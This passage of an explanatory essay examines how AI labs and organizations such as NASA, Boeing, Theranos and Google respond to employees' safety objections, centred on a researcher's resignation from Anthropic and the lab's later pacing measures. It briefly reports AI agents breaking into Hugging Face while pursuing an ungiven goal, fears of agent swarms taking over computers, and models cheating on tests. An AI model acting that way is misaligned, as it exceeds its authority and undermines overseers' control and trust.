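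Coxon also said that Anthropic had not yet cut corners. This is compatible with the charge of gambling with people's lives, because a company can follow all its procedures and still be doing something too dangerous for them to handle. But it means he wasn't reporting a broken rule. A whistleblowing hotline would have had nothing to investigate, and a manager could have truthfully told him that everyone was following policy.

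A week later he took questions on X. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a *Business Insider* report, he thought Anthropic's leaders were wrong to justify racing by its expected consequences, and that people should refuse to join such a race even if it was inevitable. He accused the company of largely starting the latest race, toward recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors). He said OpenAI had to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora, because Anthropic was pushing so hard. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the American and Chinese governments too much to believe negotiation could work.

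The first part is a moral disagreement that no test result could resolve. Whether Anthropic started a race is a question of fact, and it matters to Amodei's argument, which depends on how much Anthropic makes others hurry. Coxon had worked at both companies, so was better placed than most to judge. But OpenAI could also have dropped Sora because it cost too much to run or earned too little.

### How much weight his account deserves

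In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) dismissed the idea that humanity might be gone within five years, but valued Coxon's posts for showing what people at the two companies think. This distinction is sensible, because Coxon could learn what his colleagues fear from three years among AI researchers, but that doesn't make their fears correct.

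Marcus says Coxon spent most of the three years at OpenAI, and that false claims about the length of his time at Anthropic were circulating. According to paddo, Coxon joined Anthropic in July 2026 and left before any of his shares vested. The same post also mentions four months at the company, which doesn't fit a July start. Either way, he had little time to raise an objection internally and see the result, so his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic ignores employees who object.

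It is also relevant to the idea that money keeps employees quiet. People who leave before their shares vest give up future wealth, but they haven't yet grown used to owning it. However, colleagues who were still earning their shares soon supported him in public.

### Colleagues who agreed

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. That figure is a personal estimate, but his statement about the plan is better evidence because he runs the work.

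Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. The company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since some of the strongest safeguards in an industry may still be insufficient, but few companies would let a senior employee say so publicly.

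Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on messages in an internal group chat at Anthropic. One employee wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Another thought it was good that he had moved the discussion from the chat into the open.

Mowshowitz called the public response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a hidden opinion once others have gone first. That fits the public response, since Hubinger's post must have made it easier for less senior people to agree. It fits less well inside Anthropic, because the employees in the chat apparently already knew each other's opinions. After OpenAI's 2023 letter, employees with doubts about Altman could not tell who shared them. If these messages are typical, Anthropic's staff did not have that problem,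 at least about the size of the danger. Two messages from one chat are weak evidence, though, and the *Times* would naturally quote the most striking ones.

The same report describes staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google organizing through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. The encrypted chats suggest that some staff didn't want their managers to read what they said. The account comes from about a dozen employees of those three companies, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff were doing the same.

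According to paddo's blog, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI and 1 million for Sharma's from Anthropic. The blog attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. That probably helped, but he also posted weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and 18 minutes after *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him. Fortune reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, before many of the endorsements came.

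### The chief executive agrees too

On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

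He wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean taking long enough to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We need to slow down." He also told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of the technology.

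So Amodei accepted most of Coxon's description of the danger and rejected his conclusion. His essay was probably not only a reply to the resignation, since few companies could settle a long policy proposal and a new commitment to outside evaluators in four days. Amodei and several co-founders had also signed the cross-company staff petition on pacing, which Anthropic endorsed, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The resignation may have affected when he published or how strongly he put things, but he didn't mention his employees in either of the reasons he gave.

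### Outsiders with employee-like access

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the essay's one immediate commitment, which was to what Amodei called embedded evaluators. People from an independent group such as METR would have roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November.

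An on-site evaluator could give an employee with a concern someone to tell who doesn't depend on Anthropic for promotion and has the access to check what she says. OpenAI fired two researchers after disputes over what they had shared with outside safety groups. Such disputes are less likely when the evaluator can already read the relevant document.

However, the *Financial Times* reported in September that some Anthropic staff were uneasy about giving outsiders employee-like access. Employees aren't always the more cautious side in an argument about safety, or at least they can see different risks. Giving more people access creates more ways for secrets to leak, and Anthropic treats the theft of its models as a serious danger in itself. Outside access may also discourage some dissent. The group chat was frank partly because its members thought only colleagues were reading. If evaluators can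 read it too, some employees may write less, while others may write more because someone independent will see it.

Anthropic went ahead with the plan. If the unease was widespread, leaders overruled staff in order to accept more oversight.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the more expensive step of delaying pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

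*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay, though he thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining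 run waits.

If a lab keeps the 14-day rule as progress accelerates, the rule matters more in these forecasts because the wait recurs with each new model.

| Measure | Forecast | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks |
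| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |

The last two rows come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Thirty-seven days is about a tenth of a year, the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model overestimates how smoothly research continues without the newest system, all five figures are too low.

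Some critics were scornful, including Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After seeing the 14-day commitment, he changed the 50 to 85.

Days of delay are an incomplete measure, though. If 100 capable people spend the winter on alignment and security, they may make the next model safer even if it arrives only slightly later. That benefit is hard to forecast, and Anthropic hasn't had time to show it.

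### Influence or absorption

These events support two different accounts of dissent at Anthropic. In the optimistic account, staff and leaders share a fear of catastrophe, so staff can object bluntly without seeming disloyal, and their objections influence decisions. In the pessimistic account, leaders defuse objections by agreeing with them. Employees feel heard and the company adopts some of their language, but development continues at nearly the same speed.

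Both accounts predict a lot of open criticism, so the group chat and Hubinger's post don't show which is right. The accounts differ on how leaders respond to that criticism. If dissent has influence, Anthropic should sometimes do what objectors ask even when that gives a rival an advantage, and should do more as their warnings become more serious. If leaders absorb dissent, they should concede most when they have the least to lose, and people who reject the case for being at the frontier should never win, however senior they are or however good their evidence is.

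| Objection | Anthropic's response by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Coxon: improving models may need a temporary ban | Rejected a pause, and delayed one pretraining run |
| Coxon: private companies shouldn't decide this alone | Admitted outside evaluators, and proposed that government be able to block training and releases |
| Coxon: the labs are racing toward self-improving AI | Adopted a 14-day wait, and proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
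| Hubinger: there is no plan yet to align superintelligence | Moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work |

Every objection in the table got a response, but none of the responses fully met the objection. In September, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". The claim that it cost nothing was premature, because Anthropic has since let evaluators in, reassigned many engineers and held back a major training run. The blog also complained that Anthropic was deciding its own pace. In November, Amodei proposed giving the government power to stop the company, but proposing a law demands less of Anthropic than obeying one, and Congress may never pass it.

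The second half of paddo's verdict has held up better. According to ABC News, METR estimated weeks before the delay that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The pace doubled even though, judging by the chat, employees had been telling each other for some time that the work might be catastrophic. The later measures would slow development by days or weeks, according to the available forecasts.

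Employees' objections may have had little influence. Leaders and staff at Anthropic read the same research and watched the same incidents in the summer of 2026, so both groups could have become more worried without either persuading the other. Amodei's stated reasons fit this explanation, as does OpenAI's similar promise on outside evaluators, made the same day. Showing that dissent mattered would require a record of what Anthropic had planned before employees objected.

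On present evidence, Anthropic's staff can influence how it builds AI, but there is no sign that they can influence whether it builds AI at all. This is what we would expect from Shils's idea of a charismatic cause. Amodei may still be sincere when he agrees with critics. He has held the same view of Anthropic's purpose since he founded it, and someone who sincerely believes that a careful lab must stay in the race would have responded to Coxon as he did, though that sincerity makes little practical difference to an employee who thinks the race itself is the danger.

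January should provide a better test, because Amodei has said the delay will continue if safety progress disappoints him. Suppose Hubinger's team says the work isn't finished just as a competitor releases a stronger model. If Anthropic waits, objectors will have changed an expensive decision even though the founding argument favors going ahead. If it starts training on schedule and says it shares their concerns, the pessimistic account will look much stronger.

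## Do organizations without a charismatic founder treat objections better?

Neither NASA nor Boeing had a charismatic founder in charge when engineers raised concerns about the space shuttle *Challenger* and the 737 MAX airliner. Both went ahead, and people died. If organizations like these fail objectors in the same ways as OpenAI and Anthropic, charisma may have little to do with how the labs treated them.

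The table compares seven objections. Its two middle columns are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Objection | Founder in charge? | Strong mission? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers opposed launching *Challenger* in cold weather (1986) | No | Yes | Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart |
| Boeing engineers and test pilots questioned the 737 MAX's flight software | No | No | Boeing didn't fix the problems, and two planes crashed |
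| Theranos employees reported unreliable blood tests (2014) | Yes | Yes | The company threatened them, and regulators later stepped in |
| Google staff opposed work on military drone footage (2018) | Not directly | Partly | Google let the contract lapse |
| Timnit Gebru resisted withdrawing a paper on the risks of language models (2020) | No | Partly | She lost her job at Google |
| Meta's researchers found that Instagram harmed some teenage girls (by 2021) | Yes | Partly | Meta ignored them, according to a former employee |
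| Google DeepMind staff opposed a Pentagon contract (2026) | Of the lab, not its parent | Yes | Google signed it |

### A warning through the proper channels

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. They worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of each booster. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing a joint with a cold, hard ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening, Thiokol advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

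A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but said he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled "cold stares" from the managers. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided to recommend launching. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

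It was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had lost partly because they couldn't prove they were right. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening they had ended up trying to prove that it wasn't. If everyone had agreed that the seals had a 10% chance of failing, the launch would probably have gone well, so nobody could have proved that it was unsafe, but that risk would also have kept anyone from proving it was safe. The decision would then have depended on which side had to prove its case.

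Boisjoly believed that the managers were wrong but that the decision was theirs to make. He told the commission that he had had his say, and that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. In Weber's terms, he was accepting legal authority.

His objection never reached the people in charge of the launch. A NASA manager on the call decided not to pass it to the next level. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, spoke to a more senior official that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals. The commission concluded that NASA's top officials would almost certainly have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. The officials who later testified that they would have objected had an incentive to say this, but their claim is plausible, since they had postponed the same launch a day earlier because of high winds.

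### How a defect became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying *Challenger* because she expected to find managers breaking rules, but the original documents showed that NASA had consistently followed its procedures. The commission that investigated the accident had taken NASA's "waivers" to mean that managers were casually ignoring requirements. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that the apparent violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

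Vaughan called what had gone wrong the "normalization of deviance". Engineers expected no damage to the seals under the original design. When damage appeared, they analyzed it, decided the shuttle could tolerate it, and kept flying. They then treated similar damage on later flights as expected, and slightly worse damage as only a small step beyond it. After one seal failed in 1985, NASA restricted further launches until someone dealt with the problem, but Mulloy formally waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

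The *Challenger* disaster happened on the shuttle's 25th launch. Even if every launch had a 5% chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the shuttle's record was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. NASA's staff took each safe landing as proof of their analysis, which undermined anyone who was still worried, much as followers of a charismatic leader may undermine doubters by taking each success as proof of his gift.

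Vaughan's *System Effects* also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organization's layers hide how serious a problem is without anyone meaning to conceal it. Senior NASA officials knew about the damaged seals but depended on the project's own engineers to tell them what the damage meant. Each review passed a shorter summary upward, and these summaries tended to omit the doubts.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after foam broke off the fuel tank and struck a wing. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing while the crew was still in orbit. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was difficult because the pictures would have provided the evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers at one NASA center had kept their concerns from the shuttle's managers because they thought people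 should stick to their own expertise.

The board drew close parallels between the two accidents, but its comparison isn't an independent check on Vaughan's theory. She wrote most of the chapter containing it, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

NASA also stopped flights, sometimes for months, when engineers found faults that everyone knew could destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its routines worked reasonably well for familiar dangers but badly for ambiguous ones that the shuttle had so far survived. A frontier lab's worst risks are mostly ambiguous in this way. For example, a model that cheats on tests may have caused no serious harm in its last ten versions.

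NASA did have a sense of mission, however. The board blamed a "can-do" attitude left over from the Apollo moon landings, which could make people reluctant to say that something couldn't be done. So *Challenger* and *Columbia* are evidence that an organization can overrule objectors without a charismatic leader, but they don't rule out mission fervor as a cause.

### Boeing, with neither a founder nor a cause

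Boeing is closer to an ordinary business. Its 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, secretive management, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

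CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports the panel's finding that several engineers and test pilots expressed concerns about the software and nobody fixed the problems. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main causes. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that the committee's Republicans did not endorse it.

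Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory, told Congress in 2019 that he had urged the head of the 737 program to halt production the year before because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. People still dispute whether factory mistakes contributed to the crashes, but his account shows that a manager nobody revered could hear a warning in full and carry on.

The FAA should have provided another place to raise concerns, but its own engineers had similar trouble. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an FAA engineer who warned that the battery on another Boeing plane, the 787, could start an uncontrollable fire without a fireproof enclosure. After battery fires grounded the plane, the FAA required a steel enclosure.

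Money and competition are enough to explain most of this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes Boeing's neglect of safety work on MCAS to business pressure. The company told regulators that a similar system had worked on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Boeing behaved much as OpenAI does without believing in AGI, which is a problem for the view that OpenAI ships risky products because its staff hold that belief.

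### Theranos, with both

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, when she was 19, and told employees they were building something that would save lives. By 2014 magazines were comparing her to Steve Jobs, and former statesmen sat on its board.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two young employees, found that Theranos's devices often gave unreliable results. In 2014 Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and Holmes's romantic partner at the time, sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung raised similar problems and left too. When the journalist John Carreyrou began investigating, Theranos's lawyers threatened both with legal action. Shultz has said his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defense.

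Tyler Shultz went over Holmes's head and told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state and one of her directors, what was wrong. For a long time George believed Holmes instead. Few employees have had a better chance of a sympathetic hearing from a director, but George's admiration for the founder outweighed the family tie. The board could have done little in any case, because Holmes held more than 99% of the votes, according to Carreyrou.

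Cheung wrote to federal regulators in 2015. Their inspectors found that the laboratory was putting patients in immediate danger, and the company collapsed over the next three years. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

Fraud, rather than Holmes's charisma, may explain how Theranos treated Shultz and Cheung. Holmes and Balwani were hiding facts that would have ruined them, which gave them a reason to threaten witnesses whether or not anyone revered them. The verdicts concern what they told investors and patients, so the evidence about retaliation comes mainly from the former employees and Carreyrou. No court has found comparable fraud at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders have publicly described the dangers of their own products.

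### A paper that Google didn't want

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive jobs in December 2019 but kept a majority of the shareholder votes. A year later the company had its best-known dispute with an AI researcher.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and several co-authors had argued in a paper that large language models used too much energy, absorbed prejudices from their training data, and could mislead people with fluent text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

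Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it without allowing the required two weeks for review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information, never for how well they covered earlier research. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting her, but Google didn't take her back.

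Google's 2020 dispute resembles OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in 2026. In both, the company cited its procedures and the objector replied that nobody had enforced them that way before. Google had no leader like Altman or Amodei in 2020, so an ordinary large company can evidently have this kind of conflict without one. Written rules protect objectors only if managers apply them consistently. Otherwise, managers can use the rules to remove people for other reasons and describe the removal as routine.

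### DeepMind's founder and Google's contracts

At Google DeepMind, a founder can have influence without having the final say. Demis Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, but Google has owned it since 2014. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he sold it on the condition that the military would not use its technology in the way Google now permits.

Google staff have objected to military work several times. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under Project Maven. Employees signed an open letter and several resigned, after which Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026). In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers asked Google to drop its military customers, TIME reported. They also wanted a new governance body, and Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.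 In 2025 Google removed a published promise not to build AI for weapons.

The largest dispute came in spring 2026, when Google was negotiating to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against such work, but Google still signed the deal.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned over the deal and described his efforts to stop it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He organized a petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to fight for restrictions, and it received more than 250 signatures. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for the contract's wording, but says nobody evaluated it.

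Turner thought Dean could succeed by threatening to leave. He wrote in Transformer that Dean "is considered a saint at Google" and had "enormous leverage". Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that he used his leverage over Google's deal. Dean left the company in August, and Turner acknowledges there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract.

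Turner worked for Google, one of the largest corporations in the world, and no founder was running it, but his best plan was still to win over an admired individual. The company had plenty of rules and managers, but apparently no office that could hear his case and block the contract. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said the company responded to staff concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, which is close to what a charismatic leader asks of his followers.

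DeepMind's British staff tried a more formal route in May by asking Google to recognize two unions, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Theirs would be the first union at a frontier lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

Liguori resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and considered DeepMind a dream company. She had come to think that using AI to "benefit humanity" belonged to a fantasy world. Several colleagues left around the same time. An Israeli report on the departures, *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026), says that others feared criticism would damage their careers.

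The protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026. Hassabis led DeepMind throughout, so his leadership can't explain the difference, but the money and the political pressure both changed a great deal. The Next Web argues that Google could easily give up a few million dollars in 2018, whereas the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions. Leaked emails from 2018 suggested that executives expected Maven to grow to as much as $250 million a year, which was more than the contract's initial price but still tiny compared with Google's advertising income. At the time of the 2026 protest, the Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

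These employees mostly objected to how customers would use AI in war. Google might respond differently to a warning that a model might escape human control.

### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, runs it, and controls a majority of its votes. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified in 2021 that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Meta said she had misrepresented the research. Kroll and colleagues connect the episode to a culture that discouraged bad news and mention that Meta's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News".

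In 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta. He alleged that security failures put billions of WhatsApp users at risk, partly because about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. He also alleged that he had directly warned Mark Zuckerberg, the most powerful person at Meta, and that the company fired him for raising the problem. Meta said he had performed poorly.

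There is much less evidence about Musk's xAI. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the usual report on safety testing, and the most prominent complaints came from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 two former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, and one of them said Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Staff who agreed with him would have no reason to object, and those who disagreed may have left early.

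Staff at Google, Meta and OpenAI organized together over AI risk in September 2026, partly through encrypted chats. There are no comparable reports from xAI. Its employees may be afraid of Musk or agree with him, or reporters may not have found the ones who disagree.

### What a handful of disasters can't tell us

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so almost all of them involve objections that failed. They can't show how often each kind of organization accepts objections. Even if bureaucracies accepted 95% of serious objections and founder-led companies only 50%, the disasters could look the same.

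The organizations also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of charisma. NASA was a government agency working through contractors, Theranos was committing fraud, and Google earns most of its money from advertising. With seven cases and at least that many differences, a reader could find support for blaming charisma, money or weak regulation.

Bureaucracies may also look worse because they keep better records. Investigators could work out who said what about *Challenger*, almost hour by hour, because NASA's procedures required charts, signatures and written waivers. If a founder rejects a warning in conversation, an investigator may never learn that anyone gave it.

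A better comparison would follow one organization before and after its founder lost power. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to become chairman. A few months is too short to judge the effect on dissent, and DeepMind's trouble with its models would make the result hard to interpret.

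### What a founder seems to add

Ordinary hierarchy and some commercial or schedule pressure can produce nearly everything that has happened to objectors at OpenAI and Anthropic. At NASA and Thiokol, people with doubts stayed quiet, managers softened warnings, and past success made the worried engineers look wrong. Retaliation doesn't require a charismatic founder either. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had opposed the *Challenger* launch, after he testified about it, and restored him only after members of Congress protested.

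The clearest difference is how far the objections got. NASA's engineers failed to reach people who might well have listened, while Shultz wrote directly to Holmes, who was the person least willing to act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of warnings in a bureaucracy reach the top, and its leaders act on 80% of those. In a founder-led company, 80% of warnings reach the founder, who acts on 20% of them. Both organizations act on 16% of all warnings. If every warning reached the top, the bureaucracy would act on 80% and the founder on only 20%. Better access to a founder therefore helps much less than it appears to, unless somebody else can overrule him.

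Employees may have nobody to appeal to even if their leader isn't charismatic. Zuckerberg's voting control would protect him without charisma, and Holmes's would have protected her too. Charisma matters more when other people have the power to intervene, because it can make them unwilling to use it. George Shultz sat on the Theranos board and his grandson had worked at the company and told him about its problems, but he still trusted Holmes.

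## What gives employees the power to have objections acted on?

An employee who can't persuade a founder needs another way to make her objection hard to ignore. She may be very difficult to replace, or have hundreds of colleagues who agree with her. The law may also protect her job, or let her take the matter to someone who can overrule the founder.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because there are so few of them. It cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It puts standout researchers' pay at $5 million a year or more. According to Curi, competition between the labs has since pushed the largest packages into the hundreds of millions.

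Pay this high shows how badly a company wants to keep someone, though it can also give that person a reason to keep quiet. Curi adds that top researchers get favorable vesting schedules and a lot of freedom to criticize rivals and discuss the AI race on X.

Researchers and other employees told Curi in October 2026 that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also called off a further $25 million donation to a political group that supports AI, which some researchers had criticized in public.

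OpenAI explained its change of position differently. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives the company's policies. Sources close to the companies said executives changed position because they expected some regulation anyway and wanted to shape it.

A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner and pointed to an agreement it had just signed with the president. The complaint is fairly good evidence that researchers had some influence, since the source had no wish to flatter them, though frustrated negotiators do look for someone to blame.

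Even if the researchers deserve full credit, these were concessions on politics. Dropping a donation saves money and delays nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a particular researcher would cost a lab $100 million, and that ignoring her objection makes her 20 percentage points more likely to leave. Ignoring her then costs the lab $20 million on average. That may be enough to make the lab cancel a donation, but not to make it delay a launch if the delay would cost $300 million. Delaying would be cheaper only if more than 15 equally valuable researchers objected.

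An engineer whom the lab could replace in a month has almost no power of this kind, even if she saw the alarming test result herself. She would need a star researcher to take up her case, and that researcher may admire the founder too much to threaten to leave. The Brookings essay also concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets, and that others fill the jobs of those who resign.

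Scarcity may not last, either. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition lab employees published in July, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems could do half of what makes the researcher in the example valuable, her departure would cost the lab $50 million, and stopping the launch would take more than 30 objectors. Employees would lose bargaining power just when many of them expect the danger to be greatest.

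### What signatures can do

Employees who act together can make demands that few of them could make alone. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared weren't yet illegal.

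The letter's signers asked AI companies to give up bans on criticism and support a culture of open disagreement. They wanted an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. California later required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, though it is hard to know how much the letter influenced that requirement.

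Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signers on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later reached 1,171.

Whether the petition was dissent is debatable, because its signatories don't ask any employer to do anything. They blame competition between companies and between countries. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that both companies endorsed it from their official accounts. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg opposed it the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralized regulation was the greater danger. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it, which took more independence than signing alongside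 the boss.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". That could matter later to employees who are waiting for others to go first, as in Granovetter's threshold model, because they can now see that hundreds of colleagues have at least asked for the option of slowing down. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

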